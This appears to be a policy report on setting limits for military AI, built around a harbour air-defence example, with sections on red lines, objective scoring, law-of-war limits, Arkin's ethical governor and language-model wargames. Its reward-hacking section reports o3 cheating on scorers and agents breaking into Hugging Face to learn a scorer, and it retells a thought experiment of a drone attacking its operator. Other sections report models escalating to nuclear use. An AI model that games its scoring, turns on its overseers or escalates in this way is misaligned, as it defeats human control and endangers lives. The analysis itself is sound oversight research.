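| Nuclear launch | No separate ban | A person must stay in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Example: AI in command of nuclear arsenals |
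| Autonomous weapons | Ban those that are unpredictable or target people; restrict the rest | Left to a separate Pentagon directive | Example: any lethal autonomous weapon |
| Software that recommends targets | Outside the scope of the paper | Allowed; casualty estimates need testing and trained oversight | Not among the reported examples |
| Whom it would bind | States that join a treaty | US agencies using AI in national security systems | States, and through them AI companies |
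| Status | Proposal | Rescinded in June 2026 | Proposal |

The ICRC's proposals are the most useful guide to limits on weapons, because they explain each ban and also restrict the weapons that remain legal. Governments have not adopted them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that debate continues over which weapons to prohibit and which only to restrict. Anews reports that the Geneva talks will go on for another two years. The American list dealt better with software that advises people, and it is the only one of the two that was ever in force.

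### The end of the 2024 list

The 2024 list is no longer in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". He did not name the framework, but the Biden White House wrote it to carry out a section of that memorandum, so it almost certainly counts as "associated guidance". The civil-liberties group EPIC also treats the change as a removal of guardrails in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

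The administration's explanation, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is that the old memorandum was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Whatever its merits for the civil-rights items, that complaint is hard to apply to the rules on nuclear decisions and casualty estimates, which were removed because they belonged to the same package.

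Trump's memorandum prohibits agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It has no nuclear clause and does not mention the earlier American pledge, made in a separate statement, to keep a human in the loop. Trump ordered a new governance policy, a revised directive on autonomous weapons and a classified annex, all within 90 days. The annex could contain a nuclear rule, but the public and other governments would have no way to check.

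Apart from those few bans, the White House now requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. These requirements are sensible, but they do not bar AI from any task. A system that estimates civilian casualties can be reliable and controllable even if no trained person checks its estimates, a use that the 2024 list would have forbidden.

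### Two hard cases

Suppose a small boat with nobody visible on deck is heading fast for the ships in the harbour. It may be an unmanned boat full of explosives, or somebody may be lying in it. The port's existing limit protects only aircraft with people aboard, so it does not cover this case. This is a specification error, because nobody considered boats when writing the limit.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people does not clearly apply either, because the system is aiming at a boat. But the ICRC also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Because ferries carry civilians across the bay, the port would have to close part of the water or give the decision to an officer.

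If the 2024 American list were still in force, it might have covered the case in another way, through its rule on casualty estimates. That rule applied to "identifying the presence of noncombatants" before an attack, which is what a machine does when it declares the boat empty. But it is doubtful that the rule applied to fully autonomous weapons, because the framework left those to the Pentagon's directive. The organisers of the Global Call would forbid any lethal autonomous weapon, but a supplier could describe the interceptor as a defence against unmanned craft and deny that it is lethal.

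The wording of the limit affects when the system can fire. If 100 such boats approach in a year and four have a person aboard, a heat sensor might detect three of those people and miss the fourth, who is under a cover. A system forbidden to fire when it detects a person would then fire 97 times and kill one person, and its log would record no violations. If the limit instead forbids firing whenever a person is actually aboard, the system can't fire at all, because its sensor can't rule that out with certainty. A workable limit has to cover cases of doubt. The port could let the machine fire only at boats that a second sensor also shows to be empty and send every other boat to the officer, which would reduce the risk but not remove it.

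The other hard case is a model that ranks targets but does not fire. Suppose it sorts the day's 1,000 flying objects by threat, and the officer has time to examine the top 25. If those include 18 of the 20 hostile drones, she never looks at the other two, and the other seven objects she examines are harmless but marked as dangerous. The model's ranking determines which objects she examines and what she expects to find.

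None of the three lists would forbid it. The ICRC's definition covers only systems that apply force, and its paper explicitly excludes decision-support software. The 2024 framework might have required tests, training and human oversight, because it classed AI as "high-impact" when its output was a principal basis for risky actions. However, that framework is no longer in force.

It is difficult to write a ban that covers the model. If the government forbids officers to fire when software is their only source of information, it also forbids firing on a radar track at night, which air defences have done for decades. The government could instead permit the ranking and forbid any automatic connection between the model and the launcher. Turning the model into an autonomous weapon would then require an engineering change that an inspector could find, not just a new order. Officers could still approve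 hastily, so the port would also need rules about how much time and information they must have.

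## Writing the objective

Once a government has ruled out some functions, it has to say what the remaining systems are for. Usually, ministers set a political aim, a commander turns it into an intent, staff officers turn the intent into a task, and engineers turn the task into a score or a written instruction. People at each stage leave out reasons that seem obvious to them, and the machine has only what the engineers wrote.

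### From a political aim to a score

Commander's intent is a military term for a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. It lets subordinates drop the plan when events overtake it and still serve the purpose. In the harbour example, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Wording at the port | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Keep the port open for trade without killing bystanders | How much danger to the ships the government will accept |
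| Commander's intent | Keep ships and ferries moving, and save interceptors for a large raid | What a mistake would cost the government at home and abroad |
| Task | Stop hostile drones before they reach the ships | The ferries and the reserve of interceptors |
| Score | 10 points for each hostile drone destroyed, minus 1 for each shot | Drones that turn back, and everything else that earns no points |

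If the port jams a drone's radio link and the drone turns back, the ships are as safe as if an interceptor had hit it. The score gives no points for jamming, so a system trained on it will learn to shoot even where falling debris could hurt people. An enemy can also exploit the score by sending cheap decoys. Each decoy counts as a hostile drone, so shooting it earns a net nine points, and the system will keep shooting until the launchers are empty when the real raid arrives. The commander wanted to save interceptors for that raid, but the staff left this out when they wrote the task.

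A human subordinate often makes up for such losses without noticing. An officer told to stop drones will hold fire while a ferry passes beneath them, because she knows why the port exists. The machine will hold fire only if somebody wrote down that requirement or its training happened to include it.

Still, a narrower aim is easier to test. An engineer can count the drones a system destroys and compare two suppliers on the same day, but nobody can test in a week of trials whether the system "keeps the port open for trade." The port needs a measurable score and a record of what each stage of narrowing left out, so that someone can check whether the omissions matter.

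### Who chooses the harm figure

The score in the table has no penalty for hitting the wrong thing. A fuller version gives the value of firing at an object as

V = pB − c − (1 − p)H

where p is the probability that the object is hostile, B is the value of destroying a hostile drone, c is the cost of a shot, and H is the harm of hitting something else. For simplicity, every shot hits. Firing is worthwhile when V is above zero, which means when

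p > (c + H) / (B + H)

With B = 10, c = 1 and H = 0, the system fires whenever p exceeds 0.10. Suppose it gives 100 objects a probability of 0.15 each, and these estimates are accurate, so 15 of the objects are hostile. Firing at all 100 earns 150 points and loses 100. This is the correct decision by the system's own measure because the score rises by 50, even though the port destroys 85 birds, civilian drones and light aircraft.

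With H = 500, the threshold rises to 501/510, or about 0.98. Firing at the same 100 objects would now lose 42,450 points, so the system doesn't fire, and the 15 hostile drones among them fly on towards the ships. It also wouldn't fire at an object that is 97% likely to be a drone. A port that expects heavy attacks may find this far too cautious.

Somebody had to choose the figure of 500, and by choosing it they decided that one wrong hit is as bad as letting 50 drones through. This is a political judgment about whose lives and property to risk. Ministers may prefer not to put a number on it, but then an engineer will, perhaps by accepting a default setting.

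Many systems have no line of code labelled H, but the port can still work out the figure from the threshold. If a system fires whenever p exceeds t, it behaves as if

H = (tB − c) / (1 − t)

A supplier might set t at 0.5 so that the system fires only at objects that are more likely than not to be hostile. With the same B and c, that implies H = 8, which means the supplier has, probably without knowing it, counted the harm of a wrong hit as less than the benefit of destroying one drone.

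A single H is also too crude. Hitting a gull does almost no harm, hitting a civilian drone does some, and hitting a light aircraft kills people. The harm also depends on where the object is hit. If H is an average of all these cases, the system will hold fire too often when the object is probably a gull and not often enough when it may be a light aircraft. The port could set a separate H for each kind of object and each part of the bay, but it would then have to justify many numbers instead of one.

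The formula also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose the system reports p = 0.99 for objects of which only 90 in 100 are hostile. It calculates an average gain of 3.9 points a shot, but the actual result is an average loss of 42. Raising H can't fix this, because a system that is wrongly certain will fire whatever H is. The port's limit on firing at crewed aircraft therefore has to be separate from the formula.

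### Scoring well without doing the task

A proxy measure is something people can count that stands in for what they want. For example, the number of drones destroyed is a proxy for the safety of the ships. The proxy is useful because the two usually rise together, but a system trained hard on it will find cases where the count rises and the ships are no safer. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, a system scores well without doing the task. A system can do this without intending to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score.

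Suppose the port scores its system on the share of tracks marked hostile that it destroys. Of the 20 hostile drones, the system marks only the five slowest and destroys them all. It scores 100% while 15 drones get through. If the port instead awards points for every "hostile" object destroyed, and relies on the system's own labels, the system can raise its score by labelling gulls as drones and shooting them down. Both faults are specification errors, and they are easy to miss because the reports look excellent. The danger is greater if the commander's promotion depends on this score, because nobody at the port then has much reason to question it.

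More capable models still do this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. When one task asked for fast code, o3 found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing of the run. On another set of tasks, where it generally could not see the scoring code, it cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR later examined the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked.

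These models could read or change files on a computer. The software in an interceptor usually can't rewrite its own scorer, so the closer parallel is a general-purpose model that does tasks on the port's network. But the difference between METR's two sets of tasks suggests keeping the scoring for both systems where they can't see or alter it. The port could have a separate team judge each engagement from wreckage and camera footage.

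The best-known military example of reward hacking is a thought experiment that was first reported as a simulation. In 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society published a summary of a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Willison (2023) preserves the original wording, which describes a "simulated test" of a drone trained to destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. In that account, the drone attacked its operator because his refusals interfered with its mission. After the story spread, the society explained that Hamilton had misspoken and that this was a thought experiment from outside the military. Gizmodo quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he still thought the outcome plausible. The story illustrates how a human refusal can lower a drone's score if only destroyed targets are rewarded,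 but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

### Objectives written in prose

A language model doesn't usually calculate V. It receives an instruction in ordinary words and interprets it anew each time it runs. Suppose an officer tells the port's report-writing model to "rank today's tracks by threat to the port". Threat could mean the probability that an object is hostile, the damage it could do, or how soon it will arrive. A large, slow drone far out at sea might rank first by damage and last by arrival time. Adding "be careful with civilian aircraft" doesn't help much, because "careful" could mean a threshold of 0.6 or 0.98.

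An objective written in prose can include the reasons that the score left out. An officer can paste in the whole commander's intent, including the ferries and the reserve, and a capable model may apply it sensibly to a case nobody foresaw. But she can't check in advance how the model will interpret it. Unlike a formula, a language model may give different answers to the same inputs, because most models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A supplier can also replace the model with a newer version that interprets the same wording differently.

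NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) draws lessons from a wargame about the defence of the Arctic. One is that a credible AI adversary needs a "clear and detailed representation of strategic objectives" and transparent decision logic. The report also calls for leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture, most of which a real commander would take for granted.

### Language models in simulated crises

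Most of the public evidence on how models handle prose objectives in war comes from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model play eight invented countries for 14 one-day turns. They ran each of five models, all now old, ten times in each of three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. On every turn the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from talks to a nuclear strike, and the researchers didn't tell them the world was simulated.

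The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training on human ratings, did so in about 7%. In some runs, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern behind the jumps.

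The escalation score is itself a proxy. A posturing action scores 4 and a nuclear strike scores 60, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear strike. The researchers knew that any such weights are debatable, so they also calculated the results with two other scales.

The study's objectives for each country matter more. One country, Orange, was to expand to its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions", and several others had goals that conflicted with their neighbours'. The "neutral" situation was neutral only in that no attack had happened yet. A model that sent Orange's army across a border was arguably following its instructions. The study is therefore partly a test of the objectives, though they can't explain everything, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 played the same countries with very different results.

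Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran a more demanding version with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War rivals, through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers.

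GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when the wording of the task changed. In games without a deadline, it lost every match against another model and crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed that threshold in all of them. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called it restrained, perhaps too restrained. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave it a preference for restraint that time pressure could overcome, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

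The deadlines can't explain the whole effect, however, because Payne built them into particular scenarios, and the prompts for those scenarios were often harsher. In one, he told each leader that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, he wrote that when the alternative was national annihilation, "all options must be considered". All three cases of full nuclear war happened in these two scenarios. In a third scenario, the side with more territory on the last turn won everything, which makes a desperate final gamble rational for whoever is behind.

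The scoring of the games also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats against cities earned much less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models couldn't see these rules as numbers, but they could see who gained ground after each turn. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training, or a fear for reputation, may explain it. A simpler partial explanation is that several prompts told the leaders that backing down would bring a cascade of defections or challenges.

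In Payne's study, the choice of model affected the result, as did the rules and prompts. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The same written objective produced nearly opposite conduct in different models, so a government can't approve an instruction separately from the model that will carry it out.

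### Objections to the wargames

Much of the coverage of Payne's study focused on the 95% figure, and accounts of it conflict. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats and signals. Payne's paper gives 95% both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%. Part of the confusion may come from the ladder of options, which ranks a threat against cities above a strike on a military target. Counting every action above that strike as nuclear use would then include some threats.

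Some of the escalation was also random. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals do not separate them from deliberate choices. The objection is fair for the most extreme outcome, since two of the three nuclear wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2, were accidents. In one of them, the model had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". It had still chosen to use nuclear weapons, so the result would be less dramatic without the accidents but still not reassuring.

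A different criticism is that Rivera and colleagues prompted the models badly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly repeated their experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to write out its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped taking nuclear actions. Lowering the temperature almost to zero, without changing the instruction, cut the score by 48%. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

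Their result shows that a careful user can substantially reduce escalation by adding a few words to the prompt, though a different addition might raise it just as easily. The countries still ended the game more hostile than they began, with a final-day score of 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the addition. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their own goals. A country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the prompt produced better strategy or only more passive players.

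None of these games included human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better with the same instructions. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to act more cautiously. The closest direct test is Lamparth, Corso and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. That study used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has published the same comparison for Payne's games.

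The games are also far simpler than real crises. Countries have a few paragraphs of history, actions take effect at once, and no adviser or parliament constrains decisions. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls games played only by models a category error, because wargames exist to study how people think under strategic conditions. It accepts that such games can reveal how the models behave, which is what a government writing objectives for a model needs to know. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) they argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown.

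These studies are more useful as evidence about AI advice than as forecasts of what an AI would do with real weapons. Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but added that models already advise human strategists. The studies suggest that a model's advice can change sharply with a deadline, a sentence of background or a temperature setting, and an officer who sees only one answer has no way to notice.

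### Reviewing an objective before approval

A government can find many of these faults on paper or in a few days of trials, before it tests the whole system. A review might go as follows:

1. Put the political aim, the commander's intent, the task and the score or instruction side by side. At each step, someone from the level above lists what is missing and either restores it or accepts the loss in writing.
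2. Find every weight and threshold, work out the value of H that each one implies, and name the official who chose it. If nobody did, the objective goes back.
3. Check what the system earns by waiting, jamming, asking an officer or obeying a refusal. If each of these only costs it points, rewrite the score.
4. Give the objective to people who did not write it, and ask them to score as highly as possible while letting the ships burn.
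5. For a written instruction, run the same cases many times with the exact model the port will use. Reword the instruction, add and remove a deadline, and compare a port that is winning with one that is losing.
6. Put the scoring in the hands of people outside the system and its supplier, and approve one fixed combination of wording, weights, settings and model version. A change to any of them reopens the review.

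## Turning law and rules of engagement into limits a machine can follow

The port's objective determines which shots earn points. The law of war forbids some of those shots regardless of points, and the port's rules of engagement forbid others. To build either set of rules into a machine, lawyers and engineers must find the parts that a sensor, a clock or a counter can check, and then decide who will apply the rest.

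### The three duties

Most of the relevant law comes from Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) sets out three duties that apply when a force plans an attack.

- Distinction is the duty to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.
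- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution is the duty to take all feasible steps, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low.

These duties bind people. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassoli, who points out that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". If the port's system shoots down a light aircraft, the software has broken no law, though the commander who switched it on may have. A software limit therefore helps people meet their own duties. If they define it too narrowly, the commander can break the law even when the system stays within every limit.

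The definition of a military objective also makes it hard to write a fixed list of targets, because an object's status can change within an afternoon. A hobby drone filming the ships is a civilian object. If its owner sends the pictures to enemy gunners, the drone may become a military objective, although it looks the same on radar. The law has no middle category for such "dual-use" objects, so at any given moment each one is either a military objective or a civilian object.

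### What a machine can check

The clearest public list of checkable limits is in a negotiating draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), from the group of government experts that discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. Under the draft, states would restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake on its own. They would also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and make sure someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. In 2023, the group had asked for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

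None of this is binding yet. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a newer version of the draft from June 2026, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the final instrument should be binding. A government can adopt the same limits for its own forces without waiting. The port's version, with invented figures, might look like this:

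| Limit | At the port | What the system needs to obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Launch only where debris would fall on closed water | Its true position and a current map |
| Time | Permission lapses after six hours unless an officer renews it | A clock |
| Target type | Only uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan under three metres | Sensors that can measure wingspan and rule out a crew |
| Number of shots | No more than 30 launches a day | A counter |

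The limits on area, time and number work even if the system can't tell a gull from a drone. With a cap of 30 launches a day, the port can't make more than 30 false engagements in a day, even if the recognition software fails completely. But an enemy who learns of the cap can send 30 cheap decoys and then attack. If the area limit covers a stretch of water that the port has closed, the port's lawyers can also estimate the likely civilian harm there before anyone switches the system on.

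Other parts of the law depend on context, such as the protection of people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC's reasons for doubting that a machine can recognise surrender also apply to wounds, since a casualty and a sniper lying still look the same on a heat sensor. Air defence is one of the easier cases because the port's drones carry nobody who could surrender, while the fast boats are harder because someone may be lying in them.

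Proportionality is harder still, because it compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Someone can at least estimate the harm as a number, but the advantage depends on the plan. For example, destroying the same enemy launch site is worth more just before a raid than after a ceasefire.

Armed forces already use numbers for part of this problem. American planners estimate a strike's "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths they expect from it. Drinkall, drawing on the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, decisions on strikes with an estimate of 30 went to the defence secretary or the president. For urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, the figure was reportedly 35.

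These thresholds determine who makes the decision, not whether the strike is lawful. Lawfulness also depends on how much the target matters, so an attack expected to kill two civilians can be excessive and one expected to kill 40 may be lawful. A machine can apply such a threshold and refer the case to a person if someone supplies a sound estimate of civilian deaths.

Engineers can likewise program only part of the duty of precaution. They can make the system wait until a ferry has passed, try jamming before it shoots, or abort when a new aircraft enters the area, but nobody can list in advance every step that will be feasible on a particular night.

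### Penalties and hard limits

In the formula for the value of a shot, V = pB − c − (1 − p)H, the harm H is a penalty. With B = 10, c = 1 and H = 500, the system fires only when the probability that an object is hostile exceeds about 0.98. Suppose that a drone then gets through and sets a tanker on fire, and a shaken minister tells the engineers to raise B, the value of destroying a drone, from 10 to 1,000. The threshold becomes

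(1 + 500) / (1,000 + 500) ≈ 0.33

Nobody has changed H or decided that a pilot's life is worth less. But if the system now meets 100 objects with an accurate p of 0.34, it fires at all of them, gains 900 points and destroys 66 harmless objects. To bring the threshold back to 0.98 by changing only the penalty H, the port would have to raise it to 48,950 and recalculate it whenever anyone changed B again.

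A hard limit is separate from the formula. The system still maximizes V, but only among shots that satisfy the rule "never fire below 0.98". The threshold stays at 0.98 whatever value the minister gives B.

A hard limit can lead to deaths because it is inflexible. If an object that is 97% likely to be a drone is heading for a cruise ship with 3,000 people aboard, most officers would fire, but the rule forbids it. However, the port's figures for B and H are guesses, and frightened people revise them after an attack. That undermines the argument for using penalties instead, which is that every decision involves a trade and people who refuse to quantify it will trade inconsistently. A hard limit is most useful where the port trusts its own figures least, and the port can reduce the danger of inflexibility by sending cases just below the threshold to an officer.

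### When the probability is wrong

The rule "never fire below 0.98" restricts what the system does with its estimate of p, but it can't make the estimate correct. High accuracy can also mislead people because hostile drones are rare.

Suppose that the port's classifier, the software that sorts objects into hostile and harmless, is right 95% of the time on both kinds. On an ordinary day it flags 19 of the 20 hostile drones. It also flags 5% of the 980 harmless objects, which is 49. Of its 68 alerts, only 19 are hostile, or 28%. In general, the share of alerts that are hostile is

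s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of hostile drones that the classifier flags, f is the share of harmless objects it flags by mistake, and b is the base rate, the share of all objects that are hostile. Here b is 0.02.

Catching the last drone would hardly help, since only 20 of the 69 alerts, or 29%, would be for hostile objects. Making fewer mistakes on harmless objects would help much more. If the classifier correctly identified 99.9% of them, it would raise about one false alert a day, and about 95% of alerts would be for hostile objects. To raise that share to 98%, it would have to correctly identify about 99.96% of harmless objects.

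The base rate also changes, partly because the enemy controls it. With the original classifier, if only two of the 1,000 objects are hostile, about 4% of alerts are correct. If 200 hostile drones arrive among the usual 980 harmless objects, nearly 80% of alerts are correct. An officer who learned to trust the alerts during such a raid will trust them too much when hostile objects become rare again.

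A system can defeat the purpose of the 0.98 rule even when its log shows that it followed the rule every time. Suppose the supplier tests a better classifier, one that correctly identifies 99% of hostile objects and 99% of harmless ones, on a range with equal numbers of each. In that test, 99 in 100 alerts are correct, so the supplier has the software report p = 0.99 with each alert. At the port, the same classifier flags about 20 hostile drones and 10 harmless objects a day. Because every alert carries p = 0.99, the system fires at all 30, and a third of its shots are false engagements. Engineers can correct p for the port's base rate, but they have to update the correction as the traffic changes.

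Unfamiliar conditions can also make p unreliable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* explains that an AI model's performance can fall quickly outside the conditions of its training, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. In one of its example scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. People may not notice such failures because they can't easily inspect how the model reaches its answers. At the port, a classifier trained on summer data might report the same confidence as before when it first encounters winter geese in fog.

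A second sensor can reduce false alerts if its classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers, each 95% accurate, err independently and the system fires only when both flag an object, false alerts fall from 49 a day to about 2.5, and 88% of the remaining alerts are for hostile objects. The port would then miss two drones a day instead of one. But if both classifiers mistake the same geese for drones, the second removes almost no false alerts.

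### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build the law of war into a weapon is the "ethical governor". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (and not the Arkin who reported on blinding lasers), described a prototype with two colleagues in 2009. The US Army Research Office paid for the work. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe speeds. Theirs sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and works as follows:

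1. The control software proposes to fire.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings, the mission plan and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. The governor loads the active rules. It keeps the law of war in a long-term store, which nobody can change without a two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for the mission in a short-term one.
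4. It checks the prohibitions and blocks the shot if any of them applies.
5. It checks the obligations, and also blocks the shot unless at least one rule requires an attack on this target.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does least harm without breaking a prohibition. A table gives the harm it may accept for a target of that importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If no combination passes, it blocks the shot.
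7. When it blocks a shot, it reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the operator.

Arkin's team tried this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and allowed the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

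The prototype handles prohibitions well because each one is a condition that is either true or false. Its treatment of proportionality is less impressive. People had to rate the convoy's importance and fill in the table of acceptable harm beforehand, without knowing about the taxi. The governor applies these values consistently, but the team made them up for the demonstration.

The main objection is that the governor relies on other software to perceive the situation correctly. It receives "target discriminated" as an established fact, along with whether a soldier has surrendered or been wounded. Arkin's team accepted that accurate identification despite the fog of war was "a major assumption", which they expected technology to meet in time. The governor requires a minimum certainty before it allows a shot, but the perception software supplies that figure too. If the port put a governor behind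 a classifier that reports 0.99 certainty when the true figure is 0.67, the governor would apply its rules correctly to false inputs and allow the shots.

This objection is weaker for fixed places than for people. A governor can use a map to protect a hospital, without having to recognise it. It also acts only on attacks that other software has proposed, so when its information is wrong, the port is usually no worse off than it would be without a governor. The danger is that commanders come to rely on the governor and relax the limits on area or number that don't depend on perception.

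Arkin also argued that a robot does not need to fire in self-defence, and so might behave better than a soldier who fears for his life. That argument applies to a patrol robot whose loss would be acceptable, but the port's system protects crewed ships, so holding fire puts people at risk.

It is unclear whether any armed force adopted the design. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that "you never really know" what the Pentagon will do with a finished project.

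### Limits written in prose for language models

Rules of engagement still need to be translated into limits a machine can follow, even when a language model can read them in ordinary words. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives ten rules of engagement for a model that runs a checkpoint. One forbids lethal force "unless hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and another requires defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. No sensor measures intent, so when a camera shows a car speeding up, the model has to decide whether the driver is attacking or has missed the sign.

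Each rule also has a priority. The rule to observe and report when civilians may be present is ranked "high", below the "critical" rules. If the model treats the lower rank as permission to weigh the rule against other goals, the rule becomes a penalty again rather than a limit.

Models can pass an exam on the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American law-of-war, engagement and ethics rules. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%. One question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant advantage. The correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. The question leaves open whether 15 deaths are excessive, which a commander needs to know.

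Models also usually refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports experiments in which eight models received 322 requests designed to elicit violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and GPT-4o refused over 98%.

GPT-4o did much worse when it had to choose actions for itself. Drinkall adapted Rivera and colleagues' 14-turn crisis simulation to an air war between six invented countries. On each turn, a country could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 30, ranging from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the strikes hit purely civilian targets, such as a hospital, and five hit dual-use ones, such as a railway station. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, setting the war in the South China Sea, eastern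 Europe or the Middle East.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The setting of the war made little difference, but the share of turns that included a civilian strike rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected death toll, based on the three deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. The average rose from 16.5 to 27.7 over the same period. Because he chose the deadliest events, these figures are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths.

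Civilian strikes were still a small part of play. Excluding messages, the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a game, and LLaMA-3.1 used fewer than four on civilian targets. Half of the options were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. All three models are now old.

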